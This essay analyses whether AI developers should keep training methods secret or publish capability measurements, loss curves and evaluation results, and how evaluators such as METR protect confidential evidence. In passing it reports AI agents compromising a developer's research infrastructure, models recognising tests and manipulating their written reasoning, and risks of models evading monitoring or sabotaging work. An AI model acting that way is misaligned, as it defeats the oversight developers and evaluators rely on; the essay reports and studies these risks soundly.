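The research also suggests that progress comes mostly from a few large advances. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the estimated gain, and their inventors published both. Sixteen months of a company's secret work might include another idea that important, or only small improvements. The average rate of progress is therefore a poor guide to the value of a particular leak.

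### What a rival could do with a stolen method

A fourfold saving would not make up for a large shortage of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival that had a tenth of the leader's computing power and stole a fourfold improvement would have the equivalent of 40% of what the leader had before the improvement. It would also have fewer chips for the experiments needed to make the method work, and ByteDance's trouble with DeepSeek's published recipe suggests it might need many experiments.

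For comparison, Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer with enough money can get the same fourfold gain by waiting about ten months.

Still, a rival short of chips can be a serious competitor. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing closely with Anthropic and OpenAI despite having far fewer resources, and credits its careful work on known methods. A company that skilled would probably make good use of a stolen method.

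Better methods also help the companies that are already ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, which lets more companies afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which gives each company a better model for the same money. The leader can stay ahead even as its models' older capabilities spread to everyone else, unless models reach a ceiling where further improvement has little practical value.

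How much this reassures the leader depends on where the method came from. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 10. If a university publishes a method that makes each unit four times as effective, they have the equivalent of 400 and 40, and the leader's advantage is still 10-to-1. If the leader invents the method and keeps it secret, its advantage is 400 to 10, or 40-to-1. If the rival then steals the method, that advantage falls to 10-to-1, and the leader gains nothing because it already had the method. The performance effect is therefore a good argument for an industry in which everyone publishes, but it offers little reassurance to a company whose method has been stolen.

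Theft matters less if the secret would have got out soon anyway. Pilz and colleagues observed that better methods were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, since frontier developers had stopped publishing the details of their models. Confidentiality agreements can stop departing employees from taking documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed. Rivals also work out methods themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others identify and reverse-engineer its main advances and catch up.

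A secret can lose its value quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't directly test Amodei's claim, but the results make it risky to assume that a secret will stay valuable for 16 months.

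### What secrecy costs the developer and outside researchers

A company can also lose part of its lead by protecting it too strictly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strict compartments slow its research by 20%. After 16 months, it would have only 12.8 months' worth of new methods. By the eight-month rule, its training would then need about 1.3 times as much computing power as it would have needed without the compartments.

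If the company cared only about its average lead in months, perfect protection would justify this slowdown only if the risk of losing its whole lead to a thief were above 20% without it. Real protection would let some thieves through, so the threshold would be higher. A government worried about what the thief might build could reasonably accept a lower threshold. A company considering Level 4 or 5 has to guess how much compartments slow AI research, the most important number in this calculation, because nobody has measured it.

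Level 5's ban on routinely sharing insights with foreign governments would also hinder safety research by making it harder for the UK's AI Security Institute to examine how an American company had trained its model. Outside testers can often find out what a model does without knowing how it was trained, but a researcher who suspects that the training method caused a model's bad behavior needs to know what the method was.

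Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers should share information about their models with governments, because these developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first and society needs time to prepare before others can reproduce them. A company could report what its model can do without revealing how to build it. Keeping the method secret might give defenders longer to prepare.

Strict compartments can also cause problems inside the company. A safety team that sees only summaries of the training process may not know what to ask. Level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but at Level 5 fewer employees would know enough about the whole process to recognise that something was wrong.

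## The decision to publish capability measurements

A developer that keeps its training methods secret can still publish how well its models perform. Outside evaluators also decide whether to publish their results after each set of tests. Publishing scores may lead rivals to develop models faster, but governments and safety researchers have little else to judge a model by.

### Who can use the information

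Shevlane and Dafoe, who recounted how two students copied GPT-2, also proposed a general way to decide whether to publish risky research. They compare how much publication would help people who want to misuse the research with how much it would help people trying to stop them.

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? They might discover it themselves or hear it from each other, in which case publishing changes little.
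2. Could attackers use it? They have to notice the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may take a lot of money and skill.
3. Could defenders act on it? That depends on whether they already knew about the threat, how many of them would work on it, whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use its findings but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". The students who copied GPT-2 were in this zone, and Nvidia, which was already training larger models, was above it.

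Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because, if everyone reasoned this way, the whole field could end up publishing everything. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

The framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out competition between developers, but its questions also apply to rivals. A competitor can run most tests on a released model itself, so it learns little from a published score that it couldn't find out in a few days. It can't test an unreleased model, so a score for one gives it new information. Whether it can use that information depends on its chips and staff. A company with spare computing power can start a training run earlier, which a university department can't do.

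### Why software is a special case

Much of the early debate about publishing AI research borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who recreated GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued, citing security research, that the danger was a reason to be more open.

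Openness works well for software flaws because attackers can often find a flaw without help, and programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines.

Shevlane and Dafoe give examples from other fields where disclosure helps defenders less. Learning more about some viruses may not lead to protection, as there is still no vaccine for HIV. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. They conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. For example, no software patch can stop people from believing a fake news story.

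Anthropic's Mythos warning was about software flaws. Maintainers couldn't patch these as fast as AI found them, even though flaws that can be patched should have been an easy case for disclosure. A more general finding, such as a model's growing ability to do AI research, has no patch. The response has to come from regulators and safety teams, whose work takes months or years.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, since more people can use an idea once it is public. He thought that closer to the arrival of advanced AI, openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition between leading teams and leave them less room for precautions. Openness about safety techniques and developers' goals seemed good to him in both periods. He added that whether openness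 is good overall may depend on whose interests count, because faster progress benefits people alive now, while a careless transition could harm all later generations.

The risks Bostrom assigned to the long term could seem remote when he wrote. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so those risks deserve more weight in today's decisions.

### Christiano's case for publishing

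Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing evaluations makes AI safer even if it also attracts investment. He was mainly worried about AI systems taking control from people. He wanted evaluators to share their tests, their results and their observations of what models did well and badly. He thought they should usually share a result even if describing it meant revealing a small improvement in design.

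Christiano began with the benefits of publishing. A company that underestimates its own model may spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also tend to act on what AI can demonstrably do. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by "tens of percent". He made clear that the number was not based on any measurement, but later events support his reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Outsiders have less information than the developer, so they are in a worse position to discover such problems.

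Christiano next argued that publishing speeds up AI less than people fear. The companies pushing hardest already know roughly what models can do, and a shortage of chips and trained staff limits them more than a lack of enthusiasm does. Published evaluations therefore mostly inform outsiders. He also doubted that rivals depend on each other for ideas, since several people independently had language models write out their reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release.

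This premise has held up less well. OpenAI was as well informed as any company in September 2026, and it still started work on the Millennium problems the day it heard a rumour. The history of o1 also suggests that silence can protect a lead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company saw its first convincing results from training reasoning models in mid-2023. It kept them secret for more than a year. DeepSeek matched o1 four months after OpenAI announced it, although DeepSeek had already been working on similar methods. However, Christiano was writing about models that evaluators could already test, and his premise is much more likely to hold for those than for news of an unreleased model.

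He also argued that speeding up now partly slows progress later, because developers use up easy improvements that would otherwise have been waiting for them. Suppose a disclosure brings progress forward by one day, and progress later slows by *r* days as a result. If a day of preparation later is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net gain, in today's days, is

*rv − 1*.

Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5 for improvements to agents and that *v* was about 2, since people can study dangerous systems better once they exist. These values give a gain of zero. He considered values of *r* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. As an illustration, he imagined that somebody had spent $250 million training GPT-4 in 2012, on a larger number of worse computers. He thought the world would have been safer, because further progress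 would have been expensive and easier to regulate.

One objection is that progress builds momentum, so a faster start attracts more money and talent later. Christiano had already addressed this, and he thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. His own reasoning suggests a stronger objection. He expected *r* to be highest in areas with little investment, where plenty of easy improvements remain, and negative in areas with a lot of investment. Agents were neglected in 2023 but are now among the main products of every leading developer, so there is probably much less to gain by using up improvements early.

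Christiano also believed that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they worked in small steps that people could read and understand. A given level of ability would then require a less capable and less mysterious underlying model. Developers have since trained agents much more heavily by reinforcement learning. Pachocki reports that newer models are smarter even without writing down their reasoning, and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. OpenAI is therefore less able to rely on reading that reasoning, which leaves less reason to think that speeding up agents is safe.

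Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. The estimate didn't rely on agents being safe, so the argument can still hold if they aren't. Someone who thinks acceleration is twice as harmful as he did would still favour publishing. But a few such corrections would reverse the answer, and the harm could easily be several times greater for an unreleased model.

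Christiano did not think silence was a safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. His former team, ARC Evals, is now called METR and has become fairly open. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the designs of its agents, though Christiano hoped it would eventually share more. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on how models perform at skills relevant to speeding up AI research. It covers public models, which rivals could have tested for themselves.

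### Why Anthropic and DeepMind wanted to publish less

Two leading developers had announced a more guarded approach earlier in 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It also wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, even when it didn't publish a paper on them. The company had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

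Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI laboratory DeepMind, told *Time* magazine in January 2023 that the field had to start thinking about "freeloaders", who read published research without contributing any, and that some of them were nation states. Google, which owned DeepMind, had good reason to think about this, because its researchers had published the transformer and OpenAI had built GPT on it.

These positions conflict only partly with Christiano's. Hassabis and, for the most part, Anthropic were worried about sharing methods, while Christiano wanted to share measurements, and a company can publish its scores without revealing its methods. Anthropic's caution about demonstrations does conflict with Christiano's view, because a startling demonstration is the sort of evidence he thought governments needed.

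Anthropic has become much more open about capability measurements. It published detailed results for Mythos without putting the model on general sale, and it now reports how much of its own research AI performs. Google DeepMind became more restrictive about research papers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. At the end of November 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger TheZvi (2026) was still calling on Google to publish its pretraining figures. OpenAI had just released its own, after withholding almost everything about how it built GPT-4.

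### What OpenAI's research figures reveal

OpenAI had already started publishing details of its internal work on 6 September, in the first part of *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

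The second part of *Research acceleration*, on 18 November, gave the median as $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. In October agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

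OpenAI argues that people need to know what is happening inside AI companies before they can have a say in how far automated research should go. It also wants to encourage other developers to disclose such figures, and thinks the law should require them to. It reserves the right to protect security and proprietary information.

A competitor could use the numbers to compare its own spending on agents with OpenAI's and ask for a bigger budget. It could also use them to justify handing agents the monitoring work first and keeping its engineers on the serving code. Laboratories can use their best models internally, as The Rundown AI notes, so a rival could take rapid gains in these figures as a sign that OpenAI's next model may arrive sooner than expected.

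Readers can also use published percentages to work out quantities that a company didn't set out to report. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where the model could run. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class models started with 1 unit of computing power, they lost 0.592 units, and the other models gained 0.85 × 0.592, or about 0.50 units. Since this was a 17.2% increase, the other models started with 0.50 ÷ 0.172, or about 2.9 units. Astra-class models therefore had roughly a quarter of the computing power in these workloads before the restrictions, and about a tenth afterwards.

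Rivals would gain little from a ratio that was already a month old when OpenAI published the data. A current figure could be more useful, since it would show how much a competitor was committing to its next model.

The success rates are a poor measure of how fast OpenAI is progressing. They cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and the September charts left out cases with uncertain outcomes. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the same period, so the rise in experiments can't be attributed to agents alone. A rival that overlooked these caveats might overestimate OpenAI's lead and panic. Publishing the caveats with the numbers makes that less likely.

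### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Four days after the second set of research figures, OpenAI released something more sensitive. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 onwards. The loss is the average over many tokens of the same −log *p* penalty that a student model faces in distillation, and perplexity is another way of writing it:

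*perplexity = e^loss*

A perplexity of 2 means that a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

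Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when it reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' reasoning traces. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called more broadly for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their demand for safeguards before each step up. They wanted the limits to loosen as people became more confident in those safeguards, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

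Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. TheZvi reads the curve as showing that, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model, pretraining at OpenAI improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and was much better by GPT-6.2. The curve also includes a further gain for the next internal model, so rivals now know that OpenAI has a better model and roughly how much better its pretraining is.

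Anthropic's reply on 4 December showed what a competitor can do with such data. Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. He also combined OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, which scores models on overall ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
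|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, so the 15.5-point difference between their scores must come from later training. GPT-4.5 gained only 10 points over GPT-4o from better pretraining. Anthropic took 12 days to estimate from OpenAI's curve how much each kind of training had improved OpenAI's models. Kaplan did the same with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

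This comparison is worth much less than it once was to a company deciding how to divide its budget, because every developer has known since DeepSeek-R1 that reinforcement learning works, and all these models are more than a year old. The data points for recent and unreleased models are more valuable commercially because they show how quickly pretraining is improving now, but they don't reveal how OpenAI or Anthropic achieved the improvement.

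The curves also don't show which company is ahead. Each company measures its models on its own code, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, a problem that David Manheim (2026) raised in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* on the day of Pachocki's proposal. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, with a total penalty of 800. If one divides the code into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,250, its loss is 0.64, and it would seem to have crossed a limit of 0.70 while the first model was still well short of it. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a limit that ignored this difference would count against it. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this wouldn't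 be hard.

### Why a limit needs numbers, and how many

Companies can't agree on a limit without some evidence of what happens at different losses. They also need to know whether the others are keeping to it, because a developer that suspects its rivals of speeding ahead has little reason to hold back, as in the race models. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Rivals can't tell from outside how long such a pause lasts or how much work continues during it.

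A workable limit would also require the two companies to publish more revealing figures than they have so far. They test on different code, so neither can measure the gap between them. This protects both commercially but makes a common threshold meaningless. If both used the same code and adjusted for tokens, the threshold would be meaningful, and each would know exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

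Perplexity might be the wrong thing to limit. Companies normally want a low loss, but under a cap they would want to report a high one. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could easily raise its model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Manheim agrees but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

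Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap, with a likely range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov is unsure it would hold. Companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the delay could be shorter.

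Stein-Perlman also points out that developers would keep discovering better methods while staying under the limit. Anyone who stole those methods could use them all at once, and the pause would probably end. He would rather cap computing power, which would require companies to reveal how much of it they use.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would make the limit harder to get around. Companies would also disclose more, and a rival would probably learn more from a reliable measure of the research speedup than from a loss curve.

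A limit can work without making every one of these numbers public. Older results, which are the least useful to competitors, could be enough to choose the threshold. For new models, an outside evaluator could run the same test at each company and announce only whether it had reached the limit. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. Even a yes-or-no announcement would reveal some information, because the first company to reach the limit would have to stop there, and everyone else would know it was ahead.

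## Sharing unreleased results with outside testers

An outside evaluator could check that companies were keeping to a common limit without publishing their figures, but the companies would first have to show the evaluator those figures. Checking other claims about unreleased models involves the same difficulty, because testers can't check much with only public information and might leak anything more they are shown.

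### Why testers need more than the model

The non-profit METR had too little evidence for a confident assessment when it tested Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. The tests were meant to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough. Anthropic shared a little more evidence, which suggested that the model was roughly in line with past progress. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

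A tester who doesn't know what caused a result may also misread it. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have given it hidden instructions to refuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who can read those instructions can tell the difference. Testers also often have too little time. Outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

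Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late anyway. A company's own staff may use a model long before its release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Some models can also recognise a test. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, thinks final tests could not have caught a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It wants testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. (Apollo has been preparing to do this work, so it would benefit if companies agreed.)

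In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR wanted developers to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. It recognised that competitors might learn something useful, and that a company might avoid looking for dangers it would then have to report. It proposed that companies share different amounts with different audiences, including governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries.

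### What a rival could learn from the results

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described how sharing test results for an unreleased model could make competition more dangerous. Their co-authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who generally favoured publishing evaluations. The results can tip off competitors about a coming product, leading them to rush out their own and spend less time on safety. As in Haotian Ding's model, evidence of danger can also be a sign of general progress, so a competitor that sees a high hacking score may conclude that it is falling behind overall.

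The tests can also be hazardous. Testers often need carefully written prompts or extra training to bring out a model's abilities, and someone else could use the same techniques on a similar model. A developer could also train its model on the test questions, either to give it the dangerous ability or to make it look safe.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers promptly tell each other about important alignment problems, where a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Developers would describe the training only in outline, but give more detail if a particular class of methods was causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would report only that its model had passed a high threshold, and would wait until release to share more.

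This would keep most scores away from rivals, but the exception for training methods involves a tradeoff. If a method makes models deceptive, other developers need to know which method to avoid. They would also learn that a competitor had found it worth trying, and a developer that cared less about deception might copy it. High thresholds are also risky because a model could come very close to one without its developer warning anybody.

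A developer can also limit what rivals learn by showing the details to an outside tester that publishes only its conclusions. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to Ding's confidential channel, provided the tester keeps the details to itself.

### How METR tries to prevent leaks

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It therefore has a lot of information to keep confidential, and a careless remark about one company could easily reach another.

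In February 2026 METR described how it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which company made an unreleased model, what it can do, or when METR is testing it. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. Each level has a label that appears on documents and chat channels, so employees don't have to remember how secret something is.

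When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to the developer as the playful-panda lab. Only the researchers testing a model can question it or read its answers. They also work on a secret copy of METR's testing software, so their changes for one model don't reveal anything to colleagues working on another.

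Many of METR's rules cover ordinary conversation and office life, much as the RAND team recommended for algorithmic insights. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It warns staff about meeting titles shown on screens outside rooms, poor soundproofing, and betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

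It also warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model. Suppose people know that METR is testing a new model from one of three companies. An employee who truthfully rules out two of them has revealed the third. To avoid this, staff have to give the same non-answer whether or not METR has access. They also can't casually remark that no company's model comes close to having a certain ability, because listeners might assume they had checked.

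These rules may make testing harder. An organisation that works with several developers can notice the same problem in different models, but a researcher who sees something odd in playful-panda can't freely ask colleagues whether the model they're testing does it too. And even with codenames, a researcher will still remember one company's know-how when testing another's model.

Outsiders have also tried to break in. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to get internal data through a connection point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anyone who got into METR's most restricted files could learn about several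 developers at once, so a tester arguably needs security as good as that of the companies it tests.

Information can also leave a company for an outside organisation without permission. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the researchers of breaking its rules for handling such material. On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organisation. The accusation doesn't show that a competitor learned anything, or that the information would have helped one. But an agreed sharing arrangement would at least settle in advance what an outside safety group may see and how the group must protect it.

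### Three levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each combines a degree of access to the model with a degree of access to information about its training data, how the company has set it up for users, and the company's own test results and safety measures. The table uses test results as the example.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | When it might be suitable |
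|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, minimal | Asking questions and reading answers | General statements, such as whether its results conflict with the tester's | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, substantial | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and the ability to train the model further | Methods, number of attempts and margins of error | A model with a significant jump in ability |
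| AL3, comprehensive | Full view of the model's internal workings | Complete reports, danger thresholds and transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into a simulated computer network, and the model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts (30%). Suppose an outside tester then runs the same test, and the model succeeds in 26 of 40 (65%).

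A company that wants to disclose as little as possible might say only whether the tester's result conflicts with its own. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Such a statement is useful if the tester trusts the company, and a rival would learn almost nothing from it if it leaked. But a tester who learns only that there is a conflict can't tell whether it is serious.

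With substantial disclosure, the tester would learn how the company ran the test and how many attempts it made. The tester could then calculate that the company's true success rate probably lies between 18% and 45%, and the tester's own between 50% and 78%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A leak at this level of disclosure would give a rival an actual score for an unreleased model.

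With comprehensive disclosure, the tester could read the transcripts and find the explanation. Perhaps the company had left on safeguards that made the model refuse some steps, or had stopped the attempts too early. If the safeguards were the cause, 30% would describe the model with them working, and 65% would be closer to what it could do if somebody got around them. The transcripts might also show how the company organises its AI agents and where its safeguards fail, which would help competitors and attackers.

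For material this sensitive, Charnock and colleagues suggest removing details that aren't essential to the result, using confidentiality agreements, or showing the reports only to testers with strong security.

### How four developers shared their evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, tried out a way of using secret evidence in a public assessment. It assessed whether AI agents used inside companies could start operating without permission, and METR divided the work with those companies.

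1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full reasoning traces. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
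4. METR wrote a single public report about all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve it.

The public report opens with a statement that, except where METR noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore knew roughly how much the missing evidence mattered without learning what it was.

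The process gave each company control over its own facts but not over METR's conclusions. Some earlier agreements gave METR less freedom because they required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, for example, METR employee Lucas Sato listed what had been cut: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer passages of the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report. He said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

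METR openly acknowledged the weaknesses of the new process. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen the same four names. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

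METR depends on good relations with the companies. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR acknowledged that this dependence had influenced some of its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

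Leaving out comparisons had a benefit, since a ranking of four companies' unreleased models could make the company in last place hurry. But it also spared that company embarrassment. An outsider can't easily tell which reason was behind a particular omission, and METR may have had both in mind.

Some evidence suggests that a company can't always suppress criticism. Also in May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. However, companies may tolerate criticism of their reasoning more easily than the disclosure of an alarming test result, and published criticisms don't show how many others went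 unpublished.

### When most of the evidence is secret

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. METR could examine this material and publish its evidence and reasoning about the risks.

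METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because confidential details might help rival developers speed up.

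Under its agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe clearly without revealing secret information. The table gives a rival a few hints about where to look, but without it readers would not have known how much was missing.

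Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor could learn a lot from detailed evidence of which research tasks AI speeds up and by how much. But governments need much the same evidence to judge whether AI development is about to get faster. If they see only METR's conclusions, they have to trust its judgement.

Readers have to take a lot on trust here, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a tester reports that a model solved a problem, readers mostly have to trust that the tester is honest and competent. But when the evidence is ambiguous, an equally honest and competent tester might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders can't tell how likely that is.

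METR took a less drastic approach to secret evidence in October 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) read the unredacted report and tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so a sceptical reader could discount those parts and judge the rest. This works well when only a few points depend on secret evidence, but much less well when the company has redacted most of the important evidence.

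Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

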